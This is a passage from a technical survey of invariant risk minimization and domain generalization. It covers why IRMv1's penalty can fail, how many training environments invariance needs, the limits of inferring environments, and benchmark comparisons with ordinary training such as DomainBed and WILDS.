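The difference between the first two rows measures how much each predictor depends on colour. It is 0.49 for ERM and 0.66 for IRM with a linear classifier, so the penalty increased the dependence it was meant to remove. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, IRMv1 moves smoothly from the ERM solution to the worse one.

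All three trained predictors make the same yes-or-no decisions, because shape outweighs colour in each. They differ only in confidence. This difference may not matter much for telling digits apart, but it would matter for a reward model, because the size of the gap between two scores affects what a language model learns from them.

### One equation where many are needed

For squared error, the penalty on a predictor $f$ is zero when

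$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X^e)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X^e)\,Y^e\big],$$

which is a single equation for each environment. Full IRM requires $\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid f(X^e)=h]=h$ for every value $h$ that the predictor outputs. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, describe the difference in terms of small adjustments to the outputs. Under full IRM, no adjustment may lower the error in any environment, including one that raises only the high outputs or only the low ones. IRMv1 checks just one adjustment, rescaling all the outputs together.

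A single equation allows errors to cancel. When shape and colour both indicate $+1$, the linear version of IRM outputs 0.96. The correct average label is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other, so the output is too high in both. When shape indicates $+1$ but colour indicates $-1$, the output is 0.29 and the correct averages are 0.38 and 0.50, so the output is too low in both. Rescaling all the outputs would improve one kind of case and worsen the other by the same amount, so the penalty is zero. In the test environment, the correct averages for these two kinds of case are 0 and 0.98, respectively.

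Some algebra shows why adding environments does not help. Write $f=w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, with $a=1-2\alpha$ and $b=1-2\beta$. The equation becomes

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2w_1w_2\,ab=w_1a+w_2b.$$

Only $b$ differs between the environments, so the terms that contain it must cancel, which requires $2w_1w_2a=w_2$. One possibility is $w_2=0$, which leaves the zero predictor and the correct one, $aX_1$. The other is

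$$w_1=\frac{1}{2a},\qquad w_2=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

These extra solutions use the colour but still satisfy the equation for every value of $\beta$. When the colour is more reliable, the outputs should be larger, but they already are, because the colour agrees with the shape more often. At this value of $w_1$ the two effects balance. Kamath and colleagues found that the linear version picks the wrong predictor no matter how many training environments are added, as long as $\beta$ is below 0.28 in all of them.

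The extra solutions exist only if $a^2>1/2$, which means $\alpha$ is below 0.1464 or above 0.8536. Léon Bottou, a co-inventor of IRM, supplied this calculation. Colored MNIST has $\alpha=0.25$, so the original experiment happened to fall in the range where replacing IRM with IRMv1 is harmless. With logistic loss, the usual choice for classification, the same failure appears when $\alpha$ is below about 0.077.

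The failure was milder in real networks. On coloured digits with the second set of probabilities, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although the exact solution predicts that IRMv1 will be worse. IRMv1 looked worse in some variants where the network processed colour and shape separately. Changing two or three probabilities still removed the clear advantage that IRMv1 had on the original digits.

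Full IRM can also select a predictor that fails in a new environment. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two features, either of which gives an invariant predictor. The first feature is blank a third of the time in every environment. The second, when present, has the same relation to the label in every environment, but how often it is blank varies from almost never to almost always. If it is seldom blank in the training environments, it gives the lower training error and IRM selects it. In an environment where it is nearly always blank, the resulting predictor is no better than always predicting zero.

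### Sampling noise

These calculations assume unlimited data. In a finite sample the measured probabilities are slightly off, and requiring exact invariance can rule out the right predictor. Kamath and colleagues give an example with three training environments, (0.25, 0.1), (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.3), from which IRM with a linear classifier learns the right predictor. When they shift the numbers slightly, as sampling might, to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302), IRM returns the zero predictor, which satisfies the equation for any data. IRMv1 with a moderate $\lambda$ gives nearly the same answer for both sets, but above a certain $\lambda$ its answer for the shifted set drops abruptly to zero.

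A weak penalty has the opposite defect. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, study simple models in which the weight on a feature is the product of two trained parameters. When a shortcut's weight is small, the derivative in IRMv1 is proportional to that weight, and the penalty squares it. The penalty is therefore of fourth order in the parameters, whereas the benefit of using the shortcut is of second order and dominates near zero. For a basic penalty of this type the final weight is

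$$\frac{s-\mu}{m+\lambda\gamma},$$

where $s>\mu$ is how strongly the shortcut predicts the label, $\mu$ the strength of weight decay (a standard pull of all parameters towards zero), $m$ the curvature of the ordinary loss and $\gamma$ how much the shortcut varies between environments. Raising $\lambda$ shrinks the weight but never removes it. For IRM, higher-order terms add the possibility of sharp drops when $\lambda$ is large, and experiments with small networks showed irregular paths of this kind. A user of IRMv1 therefore has to find a penalty strong enough to make the shortcut negligible and weak enough to spare the useful feature, without test data to show where that range lies.

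### Models that fit their training data exactly

Large networks can often fit every training example. With squared error, a model whose output equals the label on every example satisfies IRMv1's equation in every environment, whichever features it uses. With logistic loss, the penalty shrinks as the model becomes more confident. A correctly classified example with an output of size $m$ contributes $m/(1+e^{m})$ to the derivative, which is 0.24 at $m=2$ and less than 0.001 at $m=10$.

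Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove a broader result that does not depend on the choice of penalty. In their setting, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the input is

$$x=y\,\mu_c+\theta\,y\,\mu_s+\text{noise},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the direction of the core feature and $\mu_s$, at right angles to it, that of the spurious one. The number $\theta$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and differs between environments. There are two training environments, one of them with $\theta=1$, and the input has more dimensions than there are training examples. The robust error of a linear classifier is its error at the worst value of $\theta$.

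The theorem covers any two samples of more than 65 examples each, provided that the spurious feature is not too strongly reversed in the second environment. For any target error, however small, there are problems of this form in which three things hold, each with probability at least 99%:

- A method that does not insist on fitting all the training data finds a classifier with robust error below the target.
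- Classifiers that fit all the training data, with some margin to spare, exist and are easy to find.
- Any learning rule that returns such a classifier has a robust error of at least one half, no better than tossing a coin.

The ideal classifier, which uses only $\mu_c$, also fits the training data in these problems, but no method can distinguish it from the other classifiers that do. With so many dimensions, only the part of a classifier that is a weighted sum of the training examples matters on new data. Fitting every example from the environment with $\theta=1$ requires giving those examples a certain total weight, and they all contain the spurious direction. If the spurious signal is strong enough relative to the core one, the classifier relies mostly on it.

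In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRMv1 and four other invariance methods clearly outperformed ERM when the input had few dimensions. Once the number of dimensions passed the low hundreds, the methods began to fit the training data perfectly and their advantage shrank, until IRMv1 performed almost the same as ERM.

Wald and colleagues looked for the same effect in Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, usually the matching one. They trained a linear classifier on random features computed from a fixed, already trained network. They used a penalty from fairness research that pushes the model to miss positive cases equally often on both backgrounds. The penalty narrowed the gap between backgrounds when the classifier could not fit all its training data, but had no useful effect with about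 1,000 features or more. This result supports the general claim about exact fitting, but it is little evidence about IRMv1 in particular because the experiment used a different penalty.

The paper's remedy is to train in two stages. The first stage fits a separate classifier in each environment, with no penalty. The second combines the classifiers' outputs using two weights. The invariance condition applies only in this second stage, preferably on data held back from the first. Two weights cannot fit hundreds of examples exactly, so the model cannot satisfy the condition just by fitting its training data perfectly. With this method, the penalty reduced the gap on Waterbirds by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

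Probes may face the same problem. A linear probe has one weight for each activation in a layer, often several thousand, so it can usually fit every example in a labelled set of a few hundred.

### Repairs to the penalty

Huh and Baidya trace the failure in the two-bit problem to the form of IRMv1's equation. It compares $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ in each environment with a quantity that itself changes from one environment to the next. They propose comparing the environments directly:

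$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X^{e})\,Y^{e}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X^{e'})\,Y^{e'}\big].$$

In the two-bit problem, this condition requires $w_1a+w_2b$ to be the same for both values of $b$, which forces $w_2=0$ and leaves no extra solutions. Huh and Baidya prove that in linear problems the condition removes every spurious feature, given enough environments that differ sufficiently from one another. They also report that the condition did much better than IRMv1 on image problems, including coloured digits, and came close to the best possible result.

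The proof assumes that the label's distribution and its relation to the stable features are the same in every environment, as in Colored MNIST. This assumption is false for the students' exam marks, where the average product of knowledge and mark is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The new condition therefore rules out the correct predictor, which IRMv1 allows. The condition is close to requiring that the features have the same distribution in every environment within each label, and it suits the same kind of data.

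Other researchers have kept the aim of IRM but changed the penalty or the training procedure. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, compared seven versions on Colored MNIST, including IRMv1, REx and methods designed for large networks. They averaged accuracy over several test environments, because testing in only one can make a model look more invariant than it is. When each training step used all 50,000 images, as was customary, average accuracy ranged from 65.4% to 67.9%. With small batches, every method improved and the range narrowed to 67.7% to 68.8%, with IRMv1 at 68.3%. The newer penalties then beat IRMv1 by at most half a point, which is less than IRMv1 gained from smaller batches.

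Another repair limits how much information the features may carry. Ahuja and colleagues (2021) introduced it for cases where the stable features completely determine the label, since ordinary IRM can fail in those cases. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a software library for testing models on data from changing sources. It cites Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), who found that this version of IRM was consistently calibrated across environments, meaning that its predicted probabilities were about equally trustworthy in each. It also cites Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), who found that IRM gave little gain over ERM on a text task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

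IRMv1 is still used for text classification. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies it and constructs the environments by varying the strength of each shortcut. This guarantees the variation that IRM needs, but only for shortcuts that someone has thought of.

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) proposes a remedy that does not rely on the penalty. It calls the evidence that IRM improves on ERM "limited", because the optimization problem is hard and a single label carries too little information to show which features a model used. Since a language model's written answer carries more information than a label, the paper sketches a procedure that puts the same question to a model under different personas, framings or languages and keeps what the answers have in common. However, answers from one model are not independent, so the procedure could expose the effects of framing but not a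 mistake that runs through all of the model's training data.

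## How much variation the training data must contain

Even with a fully repaired penalty, IRM could still produce a predictor that relies on spurious features, because the invariance requirement rules out only features whose relation to the label differs among the training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs in a simple model, which is usually more than anyone has.

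### Counting environments

In the model, the label $y$ is $+1$ with a fixed probability and $-1$ otherwise. Two groups of features depend on it:

$$z_c\sim N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The invariant features $z_c$, such as the shape of a cow, have the same mean and variance in every environment. The spurious features $z_e$, such as the colours of the landscape, have a different mean and possibly a different variance in each environment $e$. There are $d_e$ spurious features and $E$ training environments. The learner receives a mixture $x=f(z_c,z_e)$, from which it could in principle recover both sets of features. It has unlimited data, so there is no sampling noise.

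For a single feature with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the best weight is $2\mu/\sigma^2$. A spurious feature escapes IRM's constraint if this ratio happens to be the same in every training environment. That would be a rare coincidence for any one feature, but IRM is free to combine them. It needs only a direction $p$ of length 1 for which

$$p^{\top}\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{in every training environment } e,$$

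where $\tilde\mu$ is some number other than zero. The combined feature $p^{\top}z_e$ then has the same best weight, $2\tilde\mu$, in all of them. This is one equation per environment with one unknown per spurious feature, so a solution exists whenever $E\le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent.

When $f$ and the representation are linear, the number of environments determines whether IRM uses the spurious features. With $E\le d_e$, a predictor that adds this direction to the invariant features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training error than the invariant predictor, so IRM ranks it higher. With $E>d_e$, and barring coincidences among the means and variances, every solution that predicts anything ignores the spurious features. Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved that enough environments guarantee invariance in linear problems, but had not shown what happens with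 fewer.

### Two environments, two spurious features

Suppose the labels $y=\pm1$ are equally common and every feature has unit variance. One invariant feature has mean $0.5y$, and two spurious features have means $(1,0)y$ in one training environment and $(0,1)y$ in the other. Each spurious feature is informative in only one environment, so neither passes the invariance test on its own. But the direction $p=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ has mean $y/\sqrt2$ in both environments, and therefore the same best weight, $\sqrt2$. If the spurious means are $(-1,-1)y$ in a new environment, the mean along $p$ becomes $-\sqrt2\,y$, so a value that indicated $+1$ in training now indicates $-1$.

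| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments (%) | Accuracy in the new environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | 69 | 69 |
| Shared spurious direction only | 76 | 8 |
| Both | 81 | 19 |

IRM yields the predictor in the last row. Ordinary training of a linear classifier on equal amounts of data from the two environments yields exactly the same predictor, so the IRM constraint has no effect here. Penalties that compare feature distributions or risks across environments would not help either, because with equal variances the shared direction has the same distribution and the same error rate in both.

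The middle row illustrates another of the theorems. With too few environments, a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and still outperform the invariant predictor in training. This happens wherever $\sigma_e\tilde\mu$ exceeds $\lVert\mu_c\rVert/\sigma_c$, as long as the labels are not too unbalanced. In this row, the two quantities are 0.71 and 0.5.

A third training environment with mean $(1,-1)$ removes the problem. The shared direction has a mean of zero there, so its best weight is 0 instead of $\sqrt2$, and no other direction suits all three environments. A third environment with mean $(2,-1)$ would not help, because the shared direction has the same mean there as in the first two. The new environment has to differ in a way that affects the feature.

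Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the count in a simulation with three invariant and six spurious features. The invariant features alone allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the spurious ones allowed 99.8% as long as their correlation with the label held. With up to six environments, IRM generally behaved like ERM and failed badly when the researchers reversed the correlation. With seven or more, it came close to the best invariant predictor, but training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned the penalty and the learning rate carefully.

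Seven environments are easy to simulate, but most real data sets come from only a few sources, and a photograph or a paragraph may have hundreds of features that correlate with the label by accident.

### A predictor that only looks invariant

Counting equations does not work when the representation can be any function. For this case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that switches between two rules. They draw a ball around the centre of each cluster of training points, with one cluster for each label in each environment. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls, and all the features with ERM's weights outside them.

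With 100 spurious features of unit variance, a typical training point lies about 10 units from its centre. If the balls have a radius of 14.1, fewer than four training points in a million fall outside them. The predictor then agrees with the ideal one on practically all the training data, and its IRM penalty shrinks with the square of the share of points that fall outside. If the points of a new environment cluster 20 units away from every old centre, a typical point is about 22 units from each of them. It lies outside every ball, so the predictor does what ERM would have done. The predictor gets nearly every answer wrong there if the spurious correlations are strongly reversed and ERM's weights worked reasonably well in each training environment.

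The construction proves that such a predictor exists and would score well in training, but not that a network trained in the usual way would learn it. A network seems unlikely to learn a rule that changes abruptly at the surface of a ball. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the example needs training environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorize them.

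Even so, the result weakens the case for IRM. If the training environments covered the whole range of possible ones, no new environment would be far from them, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that ERM would then do just as well. IRM would therefore have to outperform ERM in environments unlike those in training, where it has no guarantee.

### Environments that differ in one respect

These results allow the spurious features to have any mean in a new environment. Often we know more about how environments can differ. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, they differ only in how often the colour disagrees with the label, and two environments are enough to identify every invariant predictor.

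Kamath and colleagues generalize this to families of environments that depend on a parameter $\theta$, such as the disagreement rate. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and every probability is an analytic function of $\theta$, which means its values on any short interval determine it everywhere, as with a polynomial. Then for almost any two environments, whatever is invariant across both is invariant across the whole family. Continuity alone is not enough. They construct a continuous family in which an invariance holds for every $\theta$ between 0 and 1/4, and so across infinitely many training environments, but fails for larger $\theta$.

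The difference from the Gaussian model comes from the number of candidate representations. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and two randomly chosen environments will almost surely expose every grouping that is not invariant. The Gaussian model has a continuum of directions, and one of them can be fitted to any two environments. For infinitely many inputs, the theorem of Kamath and colleagues therefore requires infinitely many training environments. Their proof also requires infinitely many environments for IRM with a linear classifier, the version behind IRMv1, even when there are finitely many inputs.

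So two countries may be enough if all the others differ from them in the same respect and only in degree. Whether they do has to be known from outside the training data. The theorem also assumes exact probabilities, and in a real sample the difference that exposes a bad grouping may be too small to detect.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) compare ERM and IRM on finite samples in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*. They find that if the label has the same relation to the complete input in every environment, both methods approach the same predictor at about the same rate as data grows. If some features are effects of the label, or share a hidden cause with it, ERM remains biased no matter how much data it gets, while IRM comes close to the right predictor given enough examples and environments. IRM's guarantee requires the number of environments to grow in proportion to the number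 of input dimensions $n$ for linear models, and to $n^p$ for polynomial models of degree $p$, so a cubic model with ten inputs would require on the order of a thousand environments.

Experiments on four versions of Colored MNIST roughly followed this pattern. IRM and ERM did about equally well on the version where the colour correlated with the digit only because of how the researchers selected the images. IRM had lower error on the other three. But where a hidden common cause produced the correlation, IRM's error was still 0.45, hardly better than guessing, compared with 0.7 for ERM.

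### When the stable features say everything

In the Gaussian model, the landscape adds information about the animal beyond what its shape provides. This is usually not true of pictures labelled by people, because the labeller looks only at the animal. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) calls the invariant features "fully informative" in such cases, and shows that IRM can then fail however many training environments there are.

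Their example has an invariant bit, which equals the label, and a spurious bit, which agrees with the label more than half the time. A linear classifier that gives the invariant bit a weight of 1 and the spurious bit a weight of 0.5 makes no mistakes in training. Since no classifier can do better, it satisfies IRM's constraint in every environment of this kind when the loss is the error rate. The classifier stays correct as long as the spurious feature is 0 or 1. If the feature is 10 in a new environment, it outweighs the invariant bit and the classifier always outputs 1.

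The invariant features must also stay within their training range. Linear regression does not need this condition, because a line fitted in one region determines the prediction everywhere else. But when a gap separates two classes, the boundary between them can be tilted without misclassifying any training example, so boundaries that classify the training data identically can give different predictions further out. Ahuja and colleagues prove that if the invariant features go beyond their training range, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the best possible worst-case error in linear classification.

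A predictor can still generalise when the spurious features leave their training range, provided that the invariant features stay within theirs and training also favours simplicity. Among invariant predictors with low error, the proposed method chooses the one whose output has the least entropy, a principle known as the information bottleneck. For example, if the spurious bit agrees with the label 90% of the time, a representation that keeps both bits has an entropy of 1.47 bits, while one that keeps only the invariant bit has 1 bit. In practice, the method adds another penalty, $\gamma\,\text{Var}(\Phi)$, to the IRMv1 objective, where $\text{Var}(\Phi)$ is the variance of the output and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the bottleneck.

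Simplicity cannot replace invariance, because a feature that copies the label can be simpler than the label's true causes and predict it more accurately. In theory, combining the two works in both situations, given enough environments, but the experimental results were less consistent. On a synthetic test with fully informative features and three environments, ERM had an error of 0.42 and IRM 0.45, and adding the bottleneck to either reduced the error to zero. With six environments, the error was 0.02 for ERM with the bottleneck but rose to 0.43 for IRM with the bottleneck.

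### When nobody has labelled the environments

All these results assume that someone has recorded which environment each example came from. Many data sets lack this record, so several methods try to infer the environments from the examples themselves. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is impossible without further assumptions.

Their counterexample has two binary features. In the pooled data, $X_1$ agrees with the label 75% of the time and $X_2$ agrees 85% of the time, independently of each other given the label. The pool could come from two equally large environments in which $X_1$ always agrees 75% of the time, while $X_2$ agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. It could also come from two equally large environments in which $X_2$ always agrees 85% of the time, while $X_1$ agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Both pairs of environments produce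 exactly the same pool, but the stable feature is $X_1$ in the first pair and $X_2$ in the second. The theorem extends this to any pool in which a spurious feature is related to the label.

Lin and colleagues built both histories from coloured digits, with shape as $X_1$ and colour as $X_2$. In the test environment, the unstable feature agrees with the label 10% of the time. They included two methods that infer the missing information. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) trains an ordinary model, uses it to divide the examples into environments, and then applies invariant learning. LfF (learning from failures) gives more weight to examples that a first model gets wrong.

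| Method | Given the environments? | Test accuracy, shape stable (%) | Test accuracy, colour stable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| LfF | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the stable feature only | no | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL matches IRM when shape is the stable feature, but does worse than guessing when colour is. It treats whatever an ordinary model relies on as spurious, and an ordinary model relies on colour in both cases. Its success on the original Colored MNIST therefore depended on colour being spurious there.

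Lin and colleagues propose to use side information $Z$ about each example, such as when or where someone recorded it. A function $\rho(Z)$ divides the examples into $K$ environments, and training solves

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_{\rho_k}(w,\Phi)-R_{\rho_k}(w_k,\Phi)\big].$$

The bracket measures how much better a classifier $w_k$ fitted to environment $k$ alone would do than the shared classifier. The method chooses the division to make this advantage as large as possible and the representation to make it small. When the method selects from a list of features, it finds the invariant ones under two conditions. The side information must add no information about the label once the invariant features are known, and for every spurious feature, some division must reveal that it is unstable. Lin and colleagues prove that the method fails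 if either condition is not met.

Both conditions affected accuracy in the experiments. One task was to recognize smiles in photographs of celebrities, where smiling correlated with gender in the training data. The side information did not include gender. With one annotation, whether the person looked young, accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as for ERM. With seven annotations, including eyeglasses and blond hair, it rose to 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM with the gender labels. Another task was to identify land cover in Africa after training on satellite data from elsewhere. Accuracy was 66.1% when the data were divided by location and 62.5% when they were divided by climate. Climate partly determines what grows in a place, so it carries information about the label itself.

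The judge's identity might serve as side information in preference data. This would be risky if judges disagree about what makes an answer good, because identity would then affect the label directly, and the method could discard features that matter.

### Conditions that the training data cannot confirm

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) separates the necessary conditions for success from the sufficient ones. To be the best possible in every environment, a predictor must be the best possible in each training environment, and its representation must keep all the information about the invariant features. Being the best possible in each training environment guarantees success only if a further condition holds, and any one of three is enough: the representation discards everything except the invariant features, the training environments cover every combination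 of invariant and spurious values, or the predictor remains the best possible after every transformation of the inputs that leaves the invariant features unchanged. These results assume that the training data cover every value of the invariant features.

With few environments, nobody can check whether the sufficient conditions hold. Vuong and colleagues argue that most methods still optimise for them and sometimes violate a necessary condition as a result. Their clearest example is the information bottleneck. If texture is enough to classify all the training pictures, the simplest representation leaves out shape, so the model has no useful information when texture is missing. They tested this on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, by training on three styles and testing on the fourth. Raising the strength of the bottleneck from 1 to 100 lowered accuracy from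 97.7% to 97.5% on photographs and from 82.6% to 44.1% on sketches.

This is a serious objection to using the bottleneck as a general remedy, since its default strength was 100. It also qualifies the advice to remove features that seem redundant, because a feature that adds nothing in training may be the only one that works elsewhere.

In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) calculate the highest error in a new environment that is compatible with the training data and with stated assumptions about which causal mechanisms may change. They do not guarantee that this error will be low.

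One of their examples shows why the assumptions are necessary. A predictor that uses only the causes of the label errs 20% of the time in every environment. A second predictor adds a feature $W$ that shares a hidden cause with the label, and errs at most 4% of the time in the two training environments. A third uses only $Z$, which is partly an effect of the label, and errs at most 5% of the time in those environments. In the new environment, the predictor with $W$ errs 49% of the time, while the one with $Z$ does as well as before. The noise in $W$ had hardly varied between the training environments, so the error rates there did not reveal the problem. Distinguishing the two features requires assuming that the mechanism producing $Z$ stays the same and the one producing $W$ may not. Without such an assumption, an invariance learned from examples is reliable only within the range of variation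 those examples contain.

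## What large comparisons with ordinary training found

The failures described so far come from theorems and from small problems built to expose them. In larger experiments on images, text and sensor data, invariant methods mostly did not beat ordinary training, or beat it only slightly. Researchers disagree about whether the methods are weak or the datasets contain too little of the problem that the methods address.

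### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty methods for domain generalization, but they had used different datasets and networks and often did not say how they had tuned their methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software framework that puts every method through the same procedure. Its first release had seven image datasets. Two consist of digits (Colored MNIST and a set of rotated digits), three mix photographs with drawings and other styles (PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet), one combines four photo collections (VLCS), and one consists of the wildlife camera pictures of Beery and colleagues (Terra Incognita).

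The release compared nine algorithms, including ERM and IRM. Four others match feature distributions: CORAL, MMD and two versions of domain-adversarial training. The remaining three are group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which gives more weight to environments with larger errors; Mixup, which trains on blends of examples from different environments; and a meta-learning method.

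Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn and trained networks on the others. For each method, they tried 20 random settings of hyperparameters such as the learning rate and the strength of the penalty. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices to see how much of any difference was luck. In all, they trained 45,900 networks.

Someone then has to choose one of the 20 settings, and DomainBed includes three rules for doing so:

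- Training-environment selection holds back a fifth of the data from each training environment and picks the network with the highest accuracy on those examples.
- Leave-one-out selection trains without one of the training environments, tests on it, repeats this for each of them, and picks the settings with the best average.
- Oracle selection picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the test environment.

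| Selection rule | ERM, average of seven datasets (%) | IRM, average (%) | Best method, average (%) | ERM, Colored MNIST (%) | IRM, Colored MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave one out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 (MMD) | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 (MMD) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than a point under any of the rules. A later version of the study, with fourteen algorithms, had the same result.

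Under each selection method, a single dataset accounts for most or all of the average gap between IRM and ERM. With training-environment selection, most of IRM's one-point deficit comes from DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. On the other six datasets, the two methods are 0.2 points apart on average. With oracle selection, IRM's small lead comes from Colored MNIST, and without that dataset it would trail ERM by almost two points.

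### How the selection rule decides the result

On Colored MNIST, IRM beats ERM by nearly 12 points when test data can be used to select the model, and ties with it when selection uses only the training environments. When the reversed environment is the unseen one, colour predicts the label 85% of the time in the pooled training data and shape at most 75%. If the random search produces some IRM networks with a strong penalty and some with almost none, those with almost none follow the colour and score about 85% on the held-back training examples, while those in which the penalty worked score at most 75%. Training-environment selection therefore discards the networks that learned to ignore colour.

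ERM's score of 52.0% fits the same account. DomainBed averages accuracy over three test environments, in which colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. When the 10% environment is held out for testing, a network that follows colour gets 10% right. When either of the others is held out, the training data includes the 10% environment, so colour barely predicts the label in the combined data. The network then has to learn shape, which gets about 75% right. The average of 10, 75 and 75 is about 53.

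*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) found that standard methods did badly in the environment where the link between colour and label was reversed, and well in the other two. Adding a fourth environment in which colour agreed with the label 70% of the time changed little. When the link was mostly reversed in the added environment instead, the worst accuracy came much closer to the typical one.

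Leave-one-out selection does not help here either. Of the three environments, one is used for testing and another is left out for selection, so each trial network trains on a single environment and IRM has no other to compare it with. All nine methods scored below 50%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete, and that whoever proposes the method should supply the rule. They regard choosing hyperparameters as a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the network, because it too needs an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. They accept oracle results as a way to study incomplete methods, provided that researchers label them as such and limit access to the test data. Without a limit, a researcher could train on the test environment. DomainBed allows 20 evaluations on the test data, one for each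 hyperparameter setting, and no early stopping.

### Why ERM was hard to beat

DomainBed's ERM also did better than the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found for other methods, for example 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. They suspect the improvement came from a larger network (ResNet-50, where earlier work often used ResNet-18), strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more training data.

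Augmentation means training on altered copies of each picture, such as crops, mirror images and versions with shifted colours. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as a way of removing features. A network trained on pictures of the same cow in several tints learns to rely less on tint, so ERM with augmentation already has some invariance, chosen by a person who knows that tint does not matter. Other methods can use the same techniques, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say their result does not refute earlier work.

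They also doubted that the datasets were suitable, asking why a network that has seen only photographs should be able to classify cartoons when anyone who needed a cartoon classifier would collect some cartoons. In every dataset except Colored MNIST, they noted, the environment changes what the pictures look like but probably not how a picture relates to its label. IRM addresses changes in that relation, so six of the seven datasets may hardly have tested it.

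### Data from hospitals and comment sections

*WILDS* (2020) collects datasets with shifts that occur in real applications, such as those between tissue slides from different hospitals, and compares CORAL, IRM and group DRO with ERM on them. Overall the three methods did not improve on ERM, and sometimes their accuracy was significantly worse.

The exception was CivilComments, where a model has to classify online comments as toxic or not. ERM classified 92.2% of comments correctly on average, but only 56.0% in the demographic group where it did worst. All three methods did better than ERM on the worst group, though a gap from the average remained. This result is the closest to the problem of a monitor that reacts to wording, since a comment can mention a religion or a race without being toxic.

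A single accuracy figure does not show which part of a network failed. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) divides the error in new environments into four parts by measuring four error rates. The numbers in the last column are made up for illustration.

| Error rate | What it measures | Example (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $E_0$ | error of the trained model in the training environments | 5 |
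| $E_1$ | lowest error in the new environments that any final classifier could reach on the model's features | 10 |
| $E_2$ | error in the new environments of the best single classifier for old and new environments together | 12 |
| $E_3$ | error of the trained model in the new environments | 30 |

The total is then

$$E_3=E_0+(E_1-E_0)+(E_2-E_1)+(E_3-E_2).$$

In the example, 5 points come from a poor fit to the training data, 5 from features that separate the classes less well in the new environments, and 2 from features that separate them inconsistently. The remaining 18 points come from the final classifier, because a better classifier exists for the same features.

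Galstyan and colleagues tested a version of Colored MNIST where each environment had its own colour code for the digits. Nearly all methods produced features that did not reveal which training environment a picture came from. But the features still distinguished the new environment from the training ones, and error in the new environment was usually above 80%. The features separated the classes within each environment, so the fault lay in the last two parts. One method penalizes any statistical dependence between features and environment. At the right penalty strength, its features became invariant across all environments, and its test error fell to 9%, the same as in training. A stronger penalty also destroyed useful features.

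The other pattern appeared on Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tissue slides from five hospitals. The features became about as invariant between the training hospitals and the unseen one as among the training hospitals, but invariance did not correlate with error. Among models that did well, the largest part of the error was $E_1-E_0$, the part due to tumours and normal tissue becoming harder to separate in the unseen hospital. They became harder to separate as the features became more invariant, even under plain ERM.

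Galstyan and colleagues kept the features of an already trained network fixed and fitted only the final layer. Test error was 7.0% to 7.7% with ERM and 8.1% with IRM, compared with 28.7% for ERM trained from a random start. The two set-ups also differed in network and pretraining, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of invariance, and they leave the causal question open.

Results on Camelyon17 also suggest that keeping one extra environment for choosing hyperparameters may not solve the selection problem. Accuracy in the fourth hospital had essentially no correlation with accuracy in the fifth.

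### Later comparisons

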